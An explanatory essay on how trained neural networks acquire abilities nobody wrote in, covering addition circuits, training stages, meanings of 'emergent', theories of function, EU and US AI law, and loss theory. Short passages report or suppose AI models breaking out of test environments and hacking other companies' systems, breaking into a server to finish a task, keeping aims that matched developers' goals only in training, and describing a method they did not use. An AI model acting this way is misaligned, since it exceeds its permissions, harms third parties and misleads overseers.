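# Designed for a Task or Trained on Data: Emergent Capabilities in Neural Networks

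## What developers specify and what training produces

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers write the code that combines these numbers, then train the network by running a procedure that adjusts them until it scores well on a chosen measure. Most current AI systems that write text, generate images or operate a computer work this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI, contrasts these systems, which learn how to do a task from data, with ordinary software, which follows instructions that engineers write by hand. Developers can therefore be unable to list what a model can do, even when they know everything they put into it.

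Addition is a convenient task for studying this gap because most readers know one way to add and anyone can check the answer. At least three quite different kinds of system can add.

### An adder written by hand

docs.rs, the documentation site of the Rust programming language, includes a short function for adding very long numbers piece by piece. The function adds one piece from each number, then adds the carry from the previous pair, checking for overflow both times. It stores the result and returns a carry of 1 if either addition overflowed. Python does much the same. gopy's *Objects/longobject.c (arithmetic)*, a set of notes on Python's source code, describes a single pass along the digits that accumulates the carry.

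In decimal digits, this is the addition method taught in school. For 36 + 59, the units give 15, so the program writes 5 and carries 1; the tens give 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. A person put the carry step in the program, so anyone who wants to know why the program works can point to a line. In the Rust case, a comment even records that the programmer copied the step from the standard library.

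### An adder trained only on sums

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, built adders without writing any such line. They trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) only on arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 digits. They chose two or three layers, roughly 10 million parameters, and a vocabulary of 14 tokens (the ten digits, plus and minus signs, and a few other symbols). A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, usually a word or piece of a word in a language model.

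Training then ran as a loop, and the same loop, with refinements, produces the largest commercial models.

1. The program starts the parameters at random values, so the first answers are noise.
2. It feeds in a batch of problems, 64 in this case. For each position in each answer, the network assigns a probability to every one of the 14 tokens.
3. It computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were: L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(correct token), the average over n predictions. A network that spreads its guesses evenly over 14 tokens has a loss of ln 14, about 2.64. Complete certainty in the right token every time would give 0.
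4. It computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter w, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, yields all of these rates in one backward sweep through the network.
5. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w. The step size η, called the learning rate, was 0.00008.
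6. It draws new problems and repeats.

Practical programs usually rescale the steps using a running record of past gradients, but the logic stays the same. Microgptdoc's *training loop* shows this for a common variant called Adam. Quirke and colleagues stopped training when the loss was very low, for example 2 × 10⁻⁸, which means a typical probability of about 0.99999998 on the correct token. Most of the models took under an hour to train on one graphics processor, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions.

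The training loop contains no rule for carrying, and addition appears only in the problems and their correct answers. When early models failed on long runs of carries, the researchers added more problems of that kind to the training data instead of adding a rule. The networks could not have simply stored the answers, because five-digit addition alone has 10¹⁰ distinct questions, a thousand times the number of parameters.

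The researchers had to work out which method the networks used by examining them after training. A model that writes its answer from left to right has a problem that the school method avoids, since the first digit may depend on a carry that begins at the far right. The networks handle this by sorting each pair of digits into three classes: pairs that certainly produce a carry (a sum of 10 or more), pairs that certainly do not (8 or less), and pairs that sum to 9, where the outcome depends on the digits to the right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so they stay uncertain until the units, 5 + 8, produce a carry that passes through both and makes the first digit of the answer 1.

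All 27 accurate models that could add had this same basic structure, though different parts of the network carried out each step in different models. The evidence for the structure is fairly good. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept only the 48 of 152 components they had identified as useful and replaced the rest with average values, and the model retained 94% of its accuracy. When they kept a random 48 instead, it retained none. The developers had specified the task closely, but training determined the method and which parts of the network carried it out.

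### An adder trained to predict text

A language model is trained with the same loop, using ordinary text instead of sums. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a 200-line program from 2026, is a small example. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide, reports that the program trains 4,192 parameters on 32,000 personal names, one letter at a time. In 1,000 steps the loss falls from about 3.3, the natural logarithm of the number of tokens (27), to about 2.37. At that loss, the program still typically gives the right letter a probability of only about one in eleven. The loss cannot approach zero as it did for sums, because the next letter of a name cannot be predicted with certainty.

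On a large and varied body of text, many kinds of knowledge help to lower that number, including arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A citation in an academic text reads "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The year can be predicted by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. The researchers found that the model used some of the same internal components for this prediction as for a plain sum of two numbers ending in 6 and 9.

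The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, somewhere near 92. Another works out the last digit exactly, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. Yet when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the 1. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, and having learned to do arithmetic separately, through the training loop. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes more generally that nobody designed Claude as a calculator or gave it mathematical algorithms.

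This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the small adders. Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified stand-in for the model, then check the results by intervening on the model itself. They report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other language models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three openly available models that got between 77% and 98% of two-digit sums right. These models represent each number as a position on a kind of spiral and add by something close to turning the hands of a clock.

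Training data seem to affect the method a model learns as well as its accuracy. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained from scratch on addition with models first trained on text. The models trained from scratch tracked only the rough magnitude of the answer, while those first trained on text also tracked finer properties, such as whether it was odd or even, and were more accurate. It is hard to treat this as a general law, because Quirke and colleagues also trained models from scratch and those models added almost perfectly. Those models used a separate token for each digit and trained on extra carry problems, which may account for some of the difference.

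### The stages of training a language model

Commercial language models go through the training loop many times, on different data and with different measures of success. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it.

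Post-training follows and shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), reward outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Fine-tuning is the broader term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The developer may do it during post-training, or a hospital may do it later with X-ray images.

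| Stage | What developers choose | What they leave to training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Network design and size, the data mix and its filters, the prediction objective, the amount of computing | Which patterns the network picks up, and how it represents them |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The example questions and answers | How far the behaviour extends beyond the examples |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Which outputs people judge, and by what instructions | Which qualities of an answer the model comes to favour |
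| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The graded tasks and the grader | The route by which the model gets a passing grade |

Developers can still influence what is in the right-hand column. They usually alternate between training and testing, and change the data or the rewards when a test goes badly, much as Quirke and colleagues did with their carries. But this trial and correction controls only the behaviours that somebody thought to test.

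According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A company that rewards its model for solving mathematics problems is aiming at mathematical ability. It is therefore harder to say that nobody trained a present-day commercial model for a particular ability than it was for a pure text predictor of 2020.

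### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Post-training also makes it necessary to distinguish capabilities from propensities, both of which people call "abilities" in everyday talk. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt or set-up, whether or not it usually does it, such as two-digit addition for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do several things.

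Lindsey and colleagues give a small example of what training produces. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model did not recognise the name and completed the sentence with "Pickleball". When they put the same request as a question in the usual chat format, the model apologised and did not name a sport. Guessing makes sense for text prediction, since a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence. Fine-tuning had made declining the usual response in the assistant's role, but the model still guessed when the chat formatting was left out.

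Claims about capability and propensity need different evidence. One good answer is enough to show that a model has a capability, if luck is an unlikely explanation. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a better prompt, a tool or some fine-tuning might bring the capability out. Researchers call such efforts elicitation. Claims about propensity require many trials under conditions close to those in which people will use the model.

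### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call abilities like Claude's addition emergent. The word has a long history in the sciences, and the usual reference is "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that nobody can understand large collections of particles by simply extrapolating from the behaviour of a few. In *Emergence*, a survey of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining mark, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie gives the example of a piece of gold, which is shiny although a gold atom is not. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany novelty, but McKenzie judges that neither has been shown to be necessary or sufficient for emergence.

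Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, took the idea of emergence from Anderson and narrowed it. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". On a graph of test score against scale (the size of a training run, in parameters, data or computing operations), performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. Berti and colleagues' survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), calls Wei and colleagues' definition the most used in the academic literature.

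In *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) counted at least four definitions of "emergent" in use. Two are direct opposites, since one describes a property that the model was not explicitly trained for and the other a property that it learned from its training data. Three senses are useful to distinguish here. An ability is untargeted if developers chose no part of the training to produce it. It is abrupt if it goes from near chance to well above chance over a small increase in scale. It is unpredicted if nobody forecast it from the evidence available before training.

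An ability can appear abruptly as models get larger even when developers have trained for it. Wei and colleagues list eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad" as an emergent ability. The scratchpad helped only in models of about 40 million parameters or more, but researchers had fine-tuned those models to write out the intermediate steps of such calculations.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe another ability that was trained for and appeared abruptly. They trained small networks on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. The jump appeared in all five runs they plotted, each from a different random start, so a researcher could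 have predicted it in a sixth with some confidence. The mechanism inside the networks had been developing gradually before accuracy on new examples rose.

Chess may be a case of the opposite kind, an ability that is untargeted but not very surprising. Rogers and Luccioni point out that ChatGPT produces plausible-looking but often illegal chess moves, as one should expect given how many chess transcripts are on the web. But an expectation stated afterwards is weaker than a forecast on record. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues, whom Rogers and Luccioni quote, described the language model GPT-3's skill at picking up a task from a few examples as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". They are making two separate claims, that the skill was untargeted and that it was unpredicted, and each needs its own evidence.

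Rogers and Luccioni are sceptical of the untargeted sense. If it means that the training data contained nothing relevant, nobody has shown this for any language model, and outsiders cannot test it when a company keeps its data secret. If it means only that the developers were unaware of the relevant data, then training is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". The first point seems right. Sums and explanations of sums are all over the web, so there is no reason to suppose that Claude learned to add without seeing examples. The second is less convincing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude described the textbook method when asked how it added, but used a different method to get the answer, so training data can be relevant without containing the procedure that a network ends up with.

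Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would go further and reserve the term "emergence" for cases where a network has formed new, simplified internal representations that support its performance. A jump in a test score would not qualify by itself, and neither would the many functions that engineers build into a pocket calculator. This definition is closer to Anderson's, and applying it would require inspecting the network. But most of the literature on language models does not follow it, so readers have to check which sense each writer intends.

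Whether a system was designed for an ability that training produced depends on what "designed for" means, and philosophers have competing theories of that. Two further questions are empirical. The first is what developers can predict before a training run, which might include the loss, the score on a particular test, or the emergence of an ability that no one has yet thought to test. The second is what developers can intend, in the sense of choosing data, objectives and graded tasks that give the model the abilities they want without the ones they don't.

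## What it means to say a trained system was designed for something

Translation is a useful test of what "designed for" means, because a language model can learn to translate with or without its developers' help. OpenAI's GPT-2, a text predictor from 2019, learned some French even though its developers had removed non-English web pages from the training data. *Language Models Are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) reports that a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte collection. GPT-2 could still translate some French sentences into English. It did so far less well than the best systems of the time, but Radford and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them. A company building a chat model today would more likely train it on example translations, grade its attempts and advertise the ability.

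### Intention, selection and role

On the most familiar account, a thing is for whatever its maker meant it to do. A corkscrew is for opening bottles even if it breaks the first time it is used. By this standard, the chat model is for translating and GPT-2 was not. But an intention can be broad or narrow. Radford and colleagues wanted to find out whether a text predictor would pick up tasks that nobody had set for it, so they hoped for abilities of this general kind without having French in mind. An aim as broad as "a model that can do many things" covers almost anything the model turns out to do, so it does little to distinguish the abilities the developers designed from those they got without designing them.

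Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) defines function without requiring a maker. The function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) presents a stricter theory based on a history of copying. A heart's "proper function" is whatever earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and leave descendants with hearts. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why people can call it defective.

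Training provides roughly this kind of history. When an English translation followed a French sentence in the training text, an adjustment that helped GPT-2 use the French to predict the English would have lowered the loss, and training would have favoured it. So on Wright's account, parts of GPT-2 could be for translating, even though its developers had tried to keep French out of the training data.

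Describing what training selected is harder. Suppose the training text often repeats a mistranslation. Reproducing the mistake lowers the loss, so the model predicts the text well but translates badly. Philosophers of biology have a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark moving things. One can say that evolution selected the reflex for catching flies or for catching small dark things, and the history alone may not be enough to choose between these descriptions.

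Millikan's theory is harder to apply, because training changes one network step by step and the network does not reproduce. Millikan does allow a device to pass on a function to what it produces, so the training program might give the network one. A company also copies a finished model onto many machines and keeps doing so partly because customers like its translations, which looks more like the history of copying that Millikan requires.

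Robert Cummins' "Functional Analysis" (1975) defines a component's function without reference to its history, as whatever the component does that helps explain how a larger system does something. If someone puts GPT-2 behind a website that shows French menus in English, translating is its function there, however it acquired the ability. The account is permissive, since the same ability also has a function in a fraudster's scheme for writing to victims abroad. It also makes failure harder to describe, because a component that cannot translate does not have that function at all, whereas on Millikan's account it could have the function and fail to perform it.

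| Account | GPT-2 in 2019 | Chat model trained on graded translations | Menu website built on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | Not for translating, unless one describes the aim very broadly | For translating | For translating, by the intention of the website's builder and not of OpenAI |
| History of selection | Parts of it may be for translating, if that is how they lowered the loss | For translating, since the graders selected for it | The network has the same history as before |
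| Role in a larger system | Depends on the system around it | Depends on the system around it | For translating |

Which of these senses to use depends on the purpose. Deciding whom to blame for a mistranslated medicine label requires knowing what the developer and the website's builder intended. The history of selection is more useful for predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar text, because training may have rewarded a habit that merely coincided with good translation.

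### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

A common argument holds that language models only predict the next token because that is all developers trained them to do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who says of next-token prediction that it is "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". Shanahan adds that prediction turns out to be sufficient for solving new reasoning problems, so the disagreement is mostly about whether prediction is all the models do.

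The premise no longer holds for commercial models, which developers also reward for answers that people prefer and for solutions that pass automatic checks. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such training can change what a thing is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer turned it into a toy by adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company reformulated the basic product for that purpose, so they conclude that it is still "just a water displacer". They liken language models to Play-Doh because developers reshape them to answer questions and give advice.

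This argument works if function depends on design history. On Cummins' account, function depends on what a thing does, so WD-40 is a lubricant when it lubricates a hinge, whatever it was designed for. The argument also doesn't apply to base models, which have been trained only for prediction.

Saying that a base model predicts the next token describes the form of its output, one token at a time, but doesn't specify what the network must compute to get the token right. The word "only" is therefore misleading in the claim that a base model only predicts the next token. It is equally accurate to say that a language model only multiplies and adds numbers, and nobody takes this to show that it cannot handle words.

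A standard fact of probability makes this more precise. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A document's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a program that gets each of these exactly right also produces whole documents with the correct frequencies. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls generating text token by token and generating whole documents statistically equivalent. Suppose a page gives a French sentence followed by "in English:". To assign the right probabilities to what follows, the program has to favour the translation from its first word, which may depend on the end of the French sentence. The paper also proves that if a test can tell a model's longer passages from real ones, there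 is a way to lower the model's next-token loss. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore still take account of text further ahead. The equivalence does not show that training will find a model with exactly correct probabilities.

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explains how the pressure to predict could produce particular skills. In one example, a story describes an open chest containing only an old key, and then "you" pick up the key. The story can continue with you unlocking a door, but not with you taking an apple out of the chest, which is now empty. A model that keeps track of the chest's contents will predict such stories better than one that does not. Keeping track of what each character knows also improves prediction, since characters speak and act on what they know, not on everything the reader has seen.

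Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that "just prediction" explains too little. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that description cannot explain why only one of them answers questions about 1970s pitchers well. A defender could correctly reply that the two models predict different text. But then what each model learned from its text explains the difference, and the word "just" adds nothing.

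### Reasons for caution about training on text

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is the best-known case against expecting much from text prediction. They define meaning as a relation between the forms of language and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained on form alone cannot learn that relation.

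Their thought experiment has two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues summed up this view by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning.

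Whether the octopus understands is a separate question from whether it can do the task, and the answer depends largely on what meaning is. Grzankowski and colleagues expect much of the debate to depend on distributional semantics, the view that a word's meaning lies in how people use it alongside other words. They also distinguish parrots, which mimic sounds and predict nothing, from next-word predictors, which could, at least in principle, use meanings to make their predictions.

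The claim about performance has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", found its continuations hopeless, and argued that the problem would defeat any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same year and also trained only to predict text, got nearly all two-digit sums right. This weakens the inference from "the model has no access to meaning" to "the model will fail at this task", though it doesn't refute Bender and Koller on meaning. Their octopus could learn only from two people's messages, whereas a model trained on web text can also learn from a great deal of advice about bears.

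Bender and Koller also limit their argument to training on form alone. They accept that a system might learn what computer programs mean from programs paired with tests of what they do. Reinforcement learning with automatically graded tasks provides this kind of information, so the argument applies less to current commercial models than to GPT-2.

A more durable reason for caution is that the training objective affects which abilities a model acquires and how reliable they are, even if it doesn't strictly limit them. Training rewards a text predictor for writing what is likely, whether or not it is true, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said that an unknown man played pickleball. Nolfi expects a skill to be less likely to appear the more indirectly it helps prediction. Nolfi argues that language models acquire so many skills because text is plentiful, written language is more predictable than, say,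 a robot's contact with physical objects, and prediction error is a very good measure of skill. The last reason seems overstated. Nolfi writes that any improvement in a skill lowers the error, but improving a skill that matters once in a million tokens barely changes the average error.

Nolfi also suggested that, because people wrote the training text, predicting it should require only the kinds of ability that people have, though a model might exceed people at some of them. Nolfi made an exception for systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Companies now also train language models by trial and error, so this limit would not apply to those models even if Nolfi is right about prediction.

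### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is the usual example of a simple criterion that produced complicated abilities. Nolfi describes walking, flying and communicating as side effects of small molecules replicating as efficiently as they could. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in artificial systems. When researchers selected robots for finding food, the robots also developed a way to signal to one another, and a robot hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube learned general skills for turning and moving objects. These cases show that training for one thing can produce skills for others, but they don't help much in predicting which skills a given language model will have.

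Grzankowski and colleagues draw a closer parallel. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a learner tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. One can read the weights as shares of a population and the rewards as reproductive success. Suppose two types each start with half the population, and one leaves twice as many offspring as the other. Its share grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 4/5, and eventually to almost the whole population. A learner that shifts its weights in the same proportions ends up giving almost all the weight to the more successful response.

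Richard Dawkins and others popularised the view that natural selection works only on genes. The biologist and philosopher David Hull replied by distinguishing replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as whole organisms, whose success in the world decides which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues answer the claim that language models do "just prediction" by comparing next-token prediction to the assembly of an organism from genes. Describing the prediction leaves out how the finished paragraph is organised, just as describing only the genes leaves out how the animal is organised.

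The parallel with evolution fits some kinds of training better than others. In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model tries out responses and training strengthens the successful ones. In pretraining, the program already has the correct next token and computes a gradient from it. Evolution uses no gradient and works through variation across a population, over far longer periods.

Two further differences matter more for prediction. The ancestors of birds had no examples of flight to copy, whereas the web is full of translations for a model to learn from. Someone who knows what is in the training data therefore has much better evidence of what a model will learn than an observer of early life would have had that wings would evolve. Developers also routinely look at the results partway through training, change the training conditions and start again, which nobody did during evolution.

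In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use evolution to illustrate how training could shape an AI system's propensities. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training could likewise leave an AI system with aims that matched the developers' goals only during training. The comparison is less exact because developers can test and retrain a system, but this helps only with aims that show up in tests. Other aims could go unnoticed, just as a taste for sweetness looked like a taste for energy before these sweeteners existed.

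### "Grown, not crafted"

The same book describes modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Yudkowsky and Soares mean that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers but not how those numbers produce its behaviour. An engineer who finds a fault in an ordinary program can usually trace it to a line and rewrite it. With a trained network, the usual remedy is to train it more and check its behaviour again.

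Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses a similar phrase, "creation without understanding", but calls it somewhat exaggerated because people built these networks through a targeted effort. Havlík also cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights again at random. Still, small differences at the start need not change everything that matters. The accurate adders that Quirke and colleagues trained carried out the steps of addition in different places but shared one basic method. Someone who can't predict where a network will carry out each step may still be able to predict what it will learn to do.

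We can accept the metaphor and still hold the grower responsible. Developers choose the data and the graded tasks, decide which tests to run, and set the conditions of release. "The model's hacking ability emerged" leaves out all of these decisions. A fuller account might be that a company trained a model on a large collection of software, rewarded it for finding bugs, did not check whether it could break into a network, and sold it to anyone who could pay. Writers can honestly use "emerged" to mean that nobody expected the result, but they should not use it in place of an account of what people did.

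This reply is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, because it concerns accountability rather than understanding and control. If anything, the two support each other, since a company that knows it cannot foresee what its model will do has more reason to test it before release and less excuse for not doing so. Celeste Maloy, a Republican member of the US Congress, drew a similar conclusion in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use.

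### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

Moral philosophers and lawyers commonly distinguish what a person aims at from what the person expects to happen. An effect is intended if it is the goal or a means to the goal, foreseen but not intended if the person expects it as a side effect, and unforeseen if the person did not expect it. A rough test for intention is whether the person would think the plan had failed if the effect did not occur.

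When a company trains a model to find security flaws so that programmers can fix them, finding flaws is an intended effect. The same ability also helps attackers. Any competent developer knows this, so the help to attackers is foreseen, but it is unintended because the company would be glad if it did not occur. GPT-2's ability to use French was unforeseen. When an effect is unforeseen, a court is likely to care whether a careful developer would have expected it or nobody could have.

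These categories partly overlap with the senses of "emergent". Developers may foresee an untargeted ability even though they did not intend it. An unpredicted ability is unforeseen, at least in its details. Developers can also foresee that a larger model will have some new abilities without knowing which. Nolfi similarly notes that researchers can extrapolate a larger model's overall prediction error from smaller models, but not necessarily its specific abilities. A developer's statement that "we did not foresee this" can therefore be true of a particular ability but misleading about the risk as a whole.

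What developers can foresee also changes with experience. In the same statement as Maloy, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The first such break-in may have been a surprise, but after several, a developer who runs a similar test with a similar model can hardly call another one unforeseen, even though nobody intends it.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose models in law

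The European Commission's *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore look the intention up, which is a practical advantage over most philosophical accounts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, so a provider cannot exclude every awkward use by defining the purpose narrowly.

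The EU AI Act assigns risk levels by use. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and scoring credit among the high-risk uses. Classifying by use suits a program built to score exams better than it suits a chatbot. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) observes that "intended purpose" comes from product safety law and "sits awkwardly" with products that have no single aim.

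CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives an example. Suppose Microsoft's terms forbid customers from using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. This use would change the system's intended purpose for that company, which could become the legal provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The EU has since put off the rules for high-risk uses like this until 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

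EU legislators wrote separate rules for the models underneath such products, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). These rules do not depend on a model's purpose. *Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

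Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

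Legislators thus avoided listing dangerous abilities in advance. According to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, computing is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the total includes computing used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

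A total of computing operations is useful because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model. But it does not show which abilities the model will have, and a smaller model can be dangerous too. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or the software people build around them. It also counts "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models among the risks, so the rules cover effects that no provider would list as a purpose.

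Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill is a discussion draft in the US Congress from Jacobs, Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

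If developers were liable for a model's unintended actions, they could not defend themselves by pointing to the model's stated purpose. The rule would cover both side effects the developer foresaw and complete surprises, whereas an ordinary negligence case depends largely on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. The argument for the broader rule is that the developer can test the model or hold it back, while the victim never agreed to the risk. The main argument against it is that care cannot prevent a harm nobody could have foreseen, so the rule may discourage useful products without making them safer. That objection is weaker where more testing would have revealed the ability, because the rule then gives developers a reason to test for it.

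Courts would still have to settle whose intention counts. If a customer tells a model to finish a task and the model breaks into another company's server to do it, neither the customer nor the developer intended the break-in. If the customer asked for the break-in, the customer intended it, and the developer may have foreseen that a customer would ask.

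## Theory: why one training objective can produce many abilities

Pretraining adjusts a language model to reduce a single number, its average error in predicting the next token, though courts and regulators may ask what the developer meant the model to do. Theorists have tried to explain how reducing that error can give a model arithmetic, French and many other abilities. Part of the explanation is simple algebra, and the rest depends on assumptions about the structure of text and of networks.

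### What the loss measures

The loss in the training loop is a quantity called cross-entropy. Let p(x) be the real probability that token x comes next after some piece of text, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is L = −Σ p(x) ln q(x), where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits it into two parts:

L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

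H(p) is the entropy of the data, the randomness that no model can remove. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's wrong probabilities. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

Suppose the answer to a question in the training text is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text helps predict which. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy is 0.611 nats, so the model's error is 0.082 nats, which is the most that training can remove. A sum has only one right answer, so its entropy is zero. A model that cannot add may spread its predictions over many answers, as if they were random, but its loss on them is error, not entropy.

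Text contains many kinds of passage, and the loss is an average over all of them. If a skill improves the prediction of a fraction f of tokens by s nats each, and makes no other prediction worse, it lowers the loss by f × s. This holds whether the skill is spelling, geography or subtraction. One objective therefore rewards every such skill, including skills that nobody had in mind. But this shows only that having the skill would lower the loss. The network also needs enough capacity for the skill, and the small steps of training have to lead to it.

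### A new skill can barely change the loss

Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that the answer could be any of 1,000 numbers. A model that cannot add and assigns each number equal probability has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, on that token. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Learning to add therefore lowers the loss by about 6.9 nats on each of these tokens, but it lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 6.9 / 100,000, or about 0.00007 nats.

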